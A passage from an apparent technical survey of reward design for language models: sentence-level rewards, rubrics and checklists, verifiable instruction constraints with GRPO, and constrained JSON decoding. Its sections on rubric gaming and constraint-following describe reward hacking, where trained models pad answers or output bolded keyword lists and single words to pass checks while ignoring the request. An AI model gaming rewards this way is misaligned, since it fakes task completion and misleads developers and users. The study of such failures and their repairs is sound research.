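Suppose an answer has three sentences, and only the second is false. With a factuality weight of 0.5, the sentences receive rewards of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. If the model's sentences are usually true 80% of the time, the expected reward is 0.3 per sentence, so the first and third sentences score 0.2 above expectation and the second scores 0.8 below it. If these rewards were combined into a single final score, the whole answer would receive 0.5, which is 0.4 below the expected 0.9.

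Deciding which tokens deserve that blame is called credit assignment. The algorithm Wu and colleagues used, PPO, passes each surplus or shortfall back to earlier tokens, and it shrinks by a constant factor at every step. They set the factor at 0.99 for the single score and 0.95 for the finer scores. The last token of each sentence would then get this much credit:

| Sentence | Single final score | Score per sentence |
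|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | −0.27 | −0.06 |
| 2 (false) | −0.33 | −0.73 |
| 3 (true) | −0.40 | +0.20 |

Under the single score, training discourages the true third sentence more than the false second one because the third is closer to the end. When each sentence gets its own score, most of the penalty falls on the false one. The first sentence still gets a small penalty, which is reasonable because an early sentence can lead a model into a later mistake.

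The single-score column shows a bad case. PPO uses a second network to predict the reward still to come, and if that network detects the false sentence, its prediction drops there and the penalty falls on that sentence. Averaging over many answers also helps locate the error. Finer scores help mainly by giving the algorithm the error's location, which it would otherwise have to infer.

### Less toxic text and more factual answers

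Wu and colleagues tested the effect of reward placement alone in a smaller experiment. They trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts from a set of 100,000 that tend to provoke toxic text, using Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, as the reward model. One version got a single score at the end, while the other got a score after each sentence, equal to the toxicity before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. Over a whole continuation, the sentence scores add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so the two versions get the same total reward, apart from a constant.

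The researchers measured the toxicity of the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt. It averaged 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 for the model trained with a single score and 0.081 for the one trained with sentence scores. GeDi and DExperts, which steer the text during generation, reached 0.154 and 0.136, but their text was much less fluent by an automatic measure. The sentence-score run used a beta of 0.1 and the single-score run used 0.3, and a lower beta can by itself make text less toxic. But it normally also makes text less fluent, and the sentence-score model was the more fluent of the two. A bigger weakness in the evidence is that Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the researchers couldn't tell from the test whether the model had learned to exploit Perspective's errors.

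The question-answering experiment compared the finer rewards with ordinary RLHF and with two versions of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These are the results on 948 test questions, according to the three reward models:

| Training | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 1,000 answers | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| SFT on all human-written answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |
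| SFT, then ordinary RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| SFT, then finer rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

The last model was trained on these same scores, so the human evaluation matters more. On 200 questions, workers found fewer factual errors in its answers than in those of any other model. They judged its answers more complete than ordinary RLHF's in 39 cases and less complete in 19. On overall quality it won 61 comparisons, lost 49 and tied 90. That margin could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that people liked its answers much better.

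### Choosing what to give up

Separate rewards let a developer change the balance between them. Wu and colleagues kept the weights for factuality and completeness fixed and varied only the weight for relevance:

| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
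| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

The rewards determine how long the model's answers are, without any explicit length target. Suppose the model copies a true but irrelevant sentence from a passage, and the sentence has two sub-sentences. The total reward rises by 0.5 for factuality and falls by the relevance weight for each sub-sentence. The net change is +0.1 at a weight of 0.2, −0.1 at 0.3, and −0.3 at 0.4, leaving out completeness and the KL penalty.

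Asked when the French joined the American Revolution, the model with the highest relevance weight mentioned only the secret shipments of 1775 and the treaty of 1778. With the middle weight, it added that Britain declared war on France in March 1778, and with the lowest, it also named the treaties. Removing the relevance reward raised the average length from 102 to 179 on the development questions, as the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, its answers were short and contained more invented claims.

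So the weights give developers indirect control. A developer can adjust them to get shorter answers, but those answers will contain more factual errors, and the developer has to find the right setting by trial and error.

### Finer marks since 2023

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) uses marked text to create better training pairs. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in 277 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The same model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, so each pair of successive versions differed mainly in one rewritten part. An accurate answer with an irritating last line is therefore not penalized as a whole.

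Marking a pair of answers this way took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than choosing between them. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary preference pairs, a gap that corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. Most of the gain came from the final rewrites, and adding the intermediate steps made no statistically significant difference. Training on such similar pairs can be unstable, and with DPO the model sometimes degenerated badly, so the researchers used a related method.

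The annotators' agreement on exact spans was negligible, even lower than in the 2023 study. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't show real disagreement, since nobody had to mark every fault and each annotator might accept the others' marks. Their argument seems fair for rewriting, where one valid complaint is enough to improve a sentence. Incomplete marking is more of a problem for a reward model, which has to treat unmarked text as either good or unknown.

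Automatic markers have trouble finding faults too. For *Text2Grad* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write critiques of answers and label the good and poor spans, then trained a smaller model to do the same. They report that training on this feedback works better than training on a single score. But on general questions, the smaller model found only 22% of the tokens labelled as poor, and more than half of the tokens it flagged were not labelled as poor. On code it found 71%, and 84% of its flags were correct, probably because errors in code are easier to locate.

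Some methods need no marks because they divide an existing score among the tokens. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts from scores for steps of reasoning and estimates how much each score depends on each token. *ARCA* (2026) describes other methods, including one that uses ideas from game theory to divide the credit. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) warns that this kind of division is sensitive to noise in the reward model, and that most researchers have pursued denser scores without asking which unit of text is meaningful. Dividing a score also cannot reveal an error that the reward model missed.

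A model's internal activity may offer better clues to its errors. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to find doubtful claims and score the model's attempts to retract or correct them. The full system cut false claims by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. The rest required the probes to keep running and prompt the model for corrections. Scoring a correction with a probe cost about a ninetieth as much as scoring it with the search-equipped language model that labelled the probes' training data.

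### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric splits a verdict by quality instead of by location. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong language model write a list of criteria for each prompt, about seven or eight on average, guided by a reference answer. Another language model, the grader, checks whether an answer meets each one. The reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

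A program that checks for one correct answer is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion. One example prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric for this prompt has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall to avoid (0.9), for a total weight of 5.3.

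An answer that uses the right formula and patient data but gives all 780 units without a warning would earn 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32. Another criterion requires both the calculation and a mention of the reduced dose. If the grader overlooks the second requirement, the same dangerous answer scores 0.45. A weighted sum lets good working compensate for a harmful conclusion, which a doctor wouldn't accept.

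Gunjal and colleagues got the best results when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. Compared with the same scoring without a rubric, this improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Much of the benefit may come from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. In a separate HealthBench experiment, models scored 23.9% after training with plain grades, 31.7% when the grader saw a reference answer, 35.9% with rubrics based on references, and 32.0% with rubrics written without references.

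Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, made checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. A language model grades each item from 0 to 100, with help from a program where one can check the item exactly, and DPO then trains on the better and worse answers. Compared with a leading reward model, the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were:

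| Test | Before | Checklists | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

Checklists did better than the reward model when users had set specific requirements, but worse on general requests. Grading took about four days on eight high-end processors. Grading each item fewer times could cut that by more than half, with some loss of quality.

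### Gaming the rubric

Splitting the reward into criteria doesn't stop a model from over-optimizing it. In early runs by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly, without off-topic material.

The most detailed study of this problem is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one, and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met, and this share rose to 65% during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In over a third of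 all the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as in the bicarbonate example.

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader for both training and evaluation, so their gains on HealthBench may be partly inflated. The multiple-choice results don't have this weakness.

A better grader can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader over the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

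Wu and colleagues had found much the same in 2023, when removing the relevance reward produced long, complete answers full of copied text. Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence is correlational, and all their judges were language models, but the two results agree well and suggest that rewards for including content need something to offset them.

Several groups are working on defences against reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader to study when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

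Criteria about what to avoid could help, but they are hard to write in advance. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%, perhaps because the language model that wrote the criteria had guessed the wrong pitfalls. Viswanathan and colleagues had more success by collecting answers of varying quality and then listing the ways those answers could fail. On FollowBench, checklists made this way raised the score to 75.3%, compared with 72.8% for checklists based on the instruction alone.

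## Word counts and other checkable instructions

When a language model grades answers against a rubric, its mistakes become part of the reward. Verifiable constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, don't need such a grader because a program can check them. Training on these checks makes models follow exact instructions far more often, but it can also teach them to pass the checks without answering the question.

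### Two tests of exact instructions

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular test of how well models follow checkable instructions. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as a word limit, a fixed number of bullet points, a ban on commas, or output in a given data format. In November 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts.

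Even simple checks can go wrong. If a user asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts those words in bold, a plain text comparison fails because of the asterisks used for bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore report both a strict and a loose score. The loose check removes the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is" from causing a failure, but it can also pass an answer that meets its word limit only after a line is removed. GPT-4 scored 79.3% on the loose check.

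By 2025 even models with 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that developers had fitted their models to IFEval's 25 constraint types. NVIDIA's report on Nemotron-4, for example, describes generating training data from IFEval's list of constraints. Scale Labs' leaderboard page *Instruction Following*, which the company retired in January 2025, also called IFEval prone to overfitting.

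Pyatkin and colleagues wrote a test, IFBench, with 58 constraints that neither IFEval nor their own training data contained. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another forbids consecutive words that start with the same letter. They attached most of the constraints to unpublished requests from real chatbot users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. The test has 300 prompts and is scored both strictly and loosely, like IFEval. In mid-2025 most leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%, though OpenAI's o3 did better.

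The low scores could reflect difficulty rather than overfitting, because the researchers deliberately chose hard constraints. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. In one, they trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but changed the numbers, so that it was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently did worse than a model trained on the tested range. A model trained on a wider range did as well as the one trained on the tested range, and often better. So a model can learn to follow a constraint for the numbers it was trained on without fully learning to follow it for others.

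### Training on a program's verdict

*Tulu 3* (2024) gave RLVR its name. In this method, a program replaces the reward model. Pyatkin and colleagues applied it to instructions on a larger scale. They added up to six constraints to each of a set of ordinary requests from a public dataset, avoiding contradictory combinations. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A program checked each answer against every constraint, and the answer's reward was the sum of the results, optionally weighted.

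An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, then updates the model. Instead of predicting the reward with a second network, as PPO does, GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose GRPO is used on a prompt with three constraints, and four answers meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of them. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the last one less likely. The check is exact, but the credit is spread over the whole answer, as with a single RLHF score. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and it usually includes a KL penalty.

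Rewarding a model for each constraint it meets lets it learn from hard prompts. If a model meets each of five constraints 30% of the time, independently, only 0.24% of its answers meet all five, and a group of 16 answers contains a perfect one less than 4% of the time. Under an all-or-nothing reward, most groups would score all zeros, leaving no differences in reward to learn from. With partial credit, almost every group contains better and worse answers. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two.

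The main experiment started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its DPO stage. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The biggest gain was on constraints about individual words, where the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Scores for school mathematics and general knowledge fell by 1.1 and 2.3 points. The score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general requests, fell further, from 33.5 to 21.3.

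### The same checks with preference pairs

The checking programs can also produce training pairs for DPO, so Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same prompts. Five models wrote answers, and each pair contained one that met every constraint and one that broke at least one. These are the strict scores:

| Starting model | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
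| Tülu 3 after SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO led clearly on IFEval, by 9 to 10 points. On IFBench it led by only 3.4 and 1.3 points, and with 300 prompts each score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The comparison therefore shows that GRPO is better at teaching the constraints in the training data, but not that it generalises better to new ones.

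Part of GRPO's advantage probably comes from hard prompts, which it can learn from even when no model answers them perfectly. A DPO pair needs an answer that meets every constraint, and the five models produced one only 6 to 26% of the time. Of their fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and 2% to prompts with five.

The methods also differ in whose answers they train on. DPO learned from a fixed set of answers by other models, while GRPO kept sampling from the model being trained. In experiments on mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* found that fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model worked much better than fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from fresh samples rather than the type of reward.

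### Obeying the constraint and ignoring the question

One training prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, five uses of "interview", and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model never mentioned flowers or prices. It repeated those five words in bold, which meets every constraint if the list is long enough.

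In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found similar failures with milder constraints. They asked a model to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, it gave a short, correct explanation that already passed the check. After training on checks alone, it answered only "config". Across five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, such training lowered quality by 1.26 points out of 10 even where the model met the constraint both before and after training.

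A constraint can lower quality even when the training is sound. If each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best possible summary will be poor. The judge in these experiments also rated each answer against the request without its constraints, so it may have marked down some odd wording that the constraint required. But the code prompt didn't require a one-word answer.

Yoon and colleagues set beta, the weight on the KL penalty, at 0.001, and Pyatkin and colleagues set it at zero when they trained base models. A larger beta should, in theory, discourage these answers, because a reference model seldom responds to a business problem with a list of bold words. At 0.001, making an answer 10^43 times more likely adds only about 0.1 to the penalty, while meeting one more constraint out of five adds 0.2 to the reward in Yoon and colleagues' version.

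A stronger penalty preserves quality but prevents most of the learning. For the smallest model, training with a beta of 0.001 raised the IFBench score from 22.2 to 41.4 and cut quality from 3.98 to 2.16. With beta at 0.05, quality stayed at 3.98, but the IFBench score reached only 23.0.

### Putting the question back into the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding an ordinary reward model to judge whether the answer is any good. If V is the reward from the checks and S is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

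V + 1, if V is above 0 and S is above 7

V − 0.5, if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less

V, if V is 0 or less

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. If a prompt has one constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that meets it earns 2, a poor answer that meets it earns 0.5, and a good answer that breaks it earns 0. Training still favours a poor answer that meets the only constraint over a good one that breaks it. With five constraints, a good answer can come out ahead despite breaking one, since a good answer that meets four earns 5 and a poor answer that meets all five earns 4.5.

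The combined reward produced scores of 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Training on checks alone had lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.2 points and raised the IFBench score by 19.1. The combined reward recovered most of that loss but kept less than a quarter of the gain. Its run stopped after 1,100 steps and used eight answers per prompt instead of 16, so lighter training may explain part of the difference.

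Yoon and colleagues proposed a repair, called CALIF, that needs no reward model. They start from Bayes' rule, which implies that

P(answer | request, constraints) is proportional to P(constraints met | answer, request) × P(answer | request)

The checks cover only the first factor. "Config" passes the check but is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation. CALIF therefore measures each answer's probability under the reference model, given only the request. Simply rewarding high probability failed because the smallest model learned to write long, repetitive text that was easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell to 1.91.

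CALIF rewards a range of probabilities instead. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt once with its constraints and once without them, and the average log-probabilities per token of these two answers normally set the bottom and top of the range. An answer within the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer below the range keeps its reward from the checks but gets no bonus, and an answer above it gets nothing. These are the average results on IFBench across the five set-ups:

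| Training | Constraints met | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Checks only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept about 43% of the gain without lowering quality. It also beat the original models on 40 of 45 comparisons in three other tests, while training on checks alone beat them on 14. These tests use rubrics and include requirements that no program can check. For the Tülu model that Pyatkin and colleagues had used, CALIF reached 29.8% on IFBench, almost the same as their combined reward. The similar scores from two different repairs suggest that much of that model's original gain came from neglecting the request.

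### What a high score means in 2026

On 23 November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the highest score, 83.3%, on the *IFBench Benchmark* page run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. An earlier Grok model and MiniMax-M3 both scored 82.9%, a difference of about one prompt in 300. The best models have improved greatly since mid-2025, but they still fail about one prompt in six.

A model's rank on IFBench doesn't follow its general ability. In May 2026 Ai2, the research institute that created the test, compared IFBench scores with Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 all scored 57 on the index, three points behind the leader, GPT-5.5. On IFBench, Gemini scored 77.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 73.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and two smaller Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%.

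Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis gives two reasons in the same post. The first is that AI companies concentrate on coding and tool use, and progress there rarely improves precise instruction-following. The second is that IFBench's constraints are too varied for any narrow training recipe to cover them all.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that some models score well while neglecting the request, because Artificial Analysis counts only whether answers meet the constraints. When three strong language models judged the answers of current frontier models, the models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models in a follow-up test answered well when the researchers removed the constraints, so lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 for one explanation, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote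 "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.

Ai2's own OLMo 3 models show the same pattern. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the model after RLVR met more constraints but gave worse answers than the DPO version before it. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the instruction checks may not be the only cause. Still, a model may score lower on IFBench partly because it was trained to put the answer ahead of the constraint when the two conflict.

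### Instructions that no program can check

People also ask for a casual tone, or for a summary that a child could follow, and no short program can check either, so test designers need a judge. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a test of long conversations in which a person writes one yes-or-no question for each task and a language model uses it to judge the final answer. Gupta and Siegel revised 54 tasks to reduce ambiguity, partly because some had several answers that a reasonable judge might accept. In March 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 65.7%. Models did worst at keeping track of successive versions of a text while editing it.

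*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses both a program and a language model to check answers during training. The program checks length, format and keywords, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B judges everything else, including style and content. Each gives 1 if the answer meets all the constraints assigned to it and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two.

They tested this division on pairs of answers in which one broke a constraint. In pairs that differed on a checkable constraint, programs alone picked the better answer 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.5% for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B was especially poor at judging length and keywords. On style and content, it was right in 48.1% of pairs and the programs in 13.2%. Scores below 50% on a two-way choice probably mean that ties counted as errors, but the reward is still very noisy at 48.1% accuracy.

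Training this way on 22,000 instructions raised the IFEval score of the SFT version of Tülu 3 from 68.4 to 84.5. When the researchers left out the language model and rewarded only the program's checks, the score reached 74.7. With the full method, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas training on checks alone had lowered the score in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment. The two results aren't directly comparable, because an SFT model has had no preference training and has more room to improve on general requests. A second model, already trained to reason, fell from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval 2. But the style and content constraints probably help, since a response that only listed keywords would fail most of them.

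Adding a judge makes training slower. As the judge, QwQ-32B needed eight high-end processors of its own and took up about 80% of each training step. A smaller judge with 7 billion parameters ran on one processor, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval. Rewards rose fastest when a language model did all the checking. Peng and colleagues suspect this is because such a judge was easier to exploit during training than a program.

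## Data formats that software must be able to read

Many companies now pass a model's output straight to other software, for example to fill in a database. A missing bracket usually makes a program stop with an error, even though a person reading the same output would hardly notice it. The usual format is JSON, in which a record looks like `{"name": "Ana", "age": 34}`. A developer describes the required fields in a schema, which might specify that the name is text and the age is a whole number.

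If 95% of a model's outputs are valid, 1,000 calls produce about 50 failures. A task that needs ten valid outputs in a row succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10), assuming that failures are independent. Allowing one retry per call would raise that to 97.5%, but a model that fails on a schema once will often fail on it again, and retries take time.

Training a model on the results of a program's checks, as with word counts, makes invalid output rarer. Software can also use constrained decoding, which checks the text as the model writes it and blocks every token that would break the format.

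### From a schema to a mask

By August 2024, OpenAI already offered a "JSON mode" and a way to request output that matched a schema, but Willison (2024) noted in a short blog post, *OpenAI*, that neither guaranteed valid JSON. That month, the company released a stricter feature. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored below 40% on the company's own test of complex schemas. A new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to understand such schemas, scored 93%, and 100% once the software also blocked invalid tokens.

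The rise from 40% to 93% is partly due to a better model overall, but the last seven points, from 93% to 100%, come from the blocking. At 93%, a ten-call task would succeed only 48% of the time. More training might have narrowed the gap, but blocking closes it without changing the model's parameters.

The software first converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building valid text from smaller parts. One rule might define an object as an opening brace, some fields and a closing brace, and another might let a field contain another object. Because rules can refer to themselves, the grammar can match brackets nested to any depth. Some other tools use finite-state machines, which generally can't do this because they have a fixed number of states.

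At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to valid text, sets the probabilities of the others to zero, and rescales the rest:

masked probability of a token = its probability / total probability of all allowed tokens

If a schema requires one field called "value", an opening brace is valid at the start of the output. Once the model has written `{"val`, another opening brace is no longer valid, so the software blocks it. This is called masking, and the software has to compute a new mask after every token.

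OpenAI lists some exceptions to the guarantee. The model can still refuse an unsafe request, and the program then receives a separate refusal message. An answer that reaches its length limit may stop before the final bracket. The first request with a new schema also takes longer, typically by less than ten seconds but sometimes by up to a minute. Google and Anthropic have also introduced structured outputs, according to the University of Waterloo's *Structured outputs only 75% accurate*.

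### Which schemas the guarantee covers

OpenAI's feature also supports only part of the language in which developers write schemas. To find out how much this matters, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six constrained decoding tools. These are the results for two groups of schemas from the code-sharing site GitHub, with 10 to 30 fields (easy) and 100 to 500 fields (hard):

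| Tool | Easy: accepted | Easy: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's tool rejected most of the schemas, but its output was nearly always valid for those it accepted. The other tools accepted more schemas and failed more often. Outlines failed mostly by running out of time, as Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to prepare a schema and 40 to generate the text. XGrammar often enforced rules too loosely. It allowed invalid text in at least one test case for 38 of the 45 schema language features covered by a separate test suite. The OpenAI row isn't directly comparable with the others, which used a Llama model with 1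 billion parameters, and coverage may have changed since early 2025.

Masking can make generation faster as well as slower. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token on its own, 27 to 30 with Llamacpp's grammar tool and 30 to 47 with Outlines. With Guidance it took 6 to 10, because Guidance skips the model wherever the schema allows only one possible continuation, such as the rest of a field name. Guidance performed best overall in a benchmark hosted in its own code repository, so an independent comparison would be useful.

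### How masking can change the content

Suppose a shop uses a model to label complaints, and the schema allows only "delivery problem" and "unpaid invoice". A customer writes that a parcel never came. Without the schema, the model would start its label with "un" 90% of the time, usually to write "undelivered", and with "delivery" 10% of the time. The mask, which blocks any token that would break the schema, allows "un" because "unpaid invoice" starts the same way. Once the model has written "un", the mask blocks "delivered" and the model has to finish with "paid invoice", so the shop's software receives a label that fits the schema but describes the wrong problem.

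If a model starts 90% of its labels with "un" and 10% with "delivery", and without masking 1% of the "un" labels and 90% of the "delivery" labels are valid, then it writes a valid "un" label with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and a valid "delivery" label with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. "Un" therefore begins 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%, of its valid labels. Masking raises that share to 90%.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this distortion in a real model. They prompted Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they used masking to impose a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings starting with 1, the output ended in 1 only 30% of the time. The model generated 0 as its first digit about as often as 1, and after a 0 the mask allowed only more zeros. *The Parser Already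 Knows* (2026) calculates the effect of the same grammar on a model that gives all strings equal probability. That model should output 00000 one time in 17, but masking makes it do so half the time.

The size of the distortion depends on how often the model would break the format without help. The mask changes nothing when the model's output would have been valid anyway, so for a model that is valid 93% of the time, masking can misplace at most 7% of the probability. In the complaint example, the model alone is valid only 9.9% of the time, so masking can misplace up to 90.1%. This is a good reason to train a model on schemas even if the software will enforce them.

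### Sampling valid text in the right proportions

Park and colleagues' goal, which they call grammar-aligned decoding, has the same form as the ban on curse words described earlier: invalid outputs get a probability of zero, and valid ones keep their relative probabilities. To achieve this one token at a time, the software would need to use

correct probability of a token is proportional to P(token) × c(text so far, plus the token)

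where c is the probability that the text would end up valid if the model continued freely. Ordinary masking replaces c with 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely it is. For the complaint labels, c is 0.01 after "un" and 0.9 after "delivery", which gives the 9% calculated above.

Computing c exactly would normally mean considering every possible continuation. Rejection sampling, which discards invalid answers and samples again, gives the right proportions, but it would take about ten attempts for each complaint label. A model whose output is valid 93% of the time needs only 1.08 attempts on average, while a long output in a format the model rarely produces correctly could take millions.

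The ASAp method starts as ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimates of c to match. After sampling 00000, for example, it estimates that almost none of the text starting with 0 is valid, so it chooses 0 much less often next time. Park and colleagues, who developed the method, prove that the estimates approach the true values as samples accumulate.

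ASAp can take a great many samples to correct the distribution of outputs. Its experiments drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, most of which involved writing small programs, and on some problems the distribution barely improved. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking only 12 times. On another, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and masking 363, because masking happened to favour the likeliest answer. Overall, ASAp had no strong effect on how many problems the model solved. Drawing 2,000 samples is impractical for a developer who needs one record per request, and may bring little benefit. The proportions of different outputs matter more to someone generating many of them, such as random test cases for a program.

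Later work aims to reduce the computation needed for the correction. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method that reaches the right proportions through a series of random changes. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to suit the grammar. Its reward, computed by a frozen copy of the model, combines how likely the output is given the input with how well the input can be recovered from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved on plain masking by an average of 9.8 points, with no extra computation when the model runs.

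The distortion also persists when a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them, a common way to speed up generation. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that combining this method with a grammar still samples from the distribution produced by masking invalid tokens at each step.

### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

A format could also make a model worse at solving the problem itself. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with structured formats on several tasks. These are the percentages of school mathematics problems that four models got right when the prompt asked for free text, for JSON of any kind, or for JSON that followed a schema:

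| Model | Free text | Any JSON | JSON with a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
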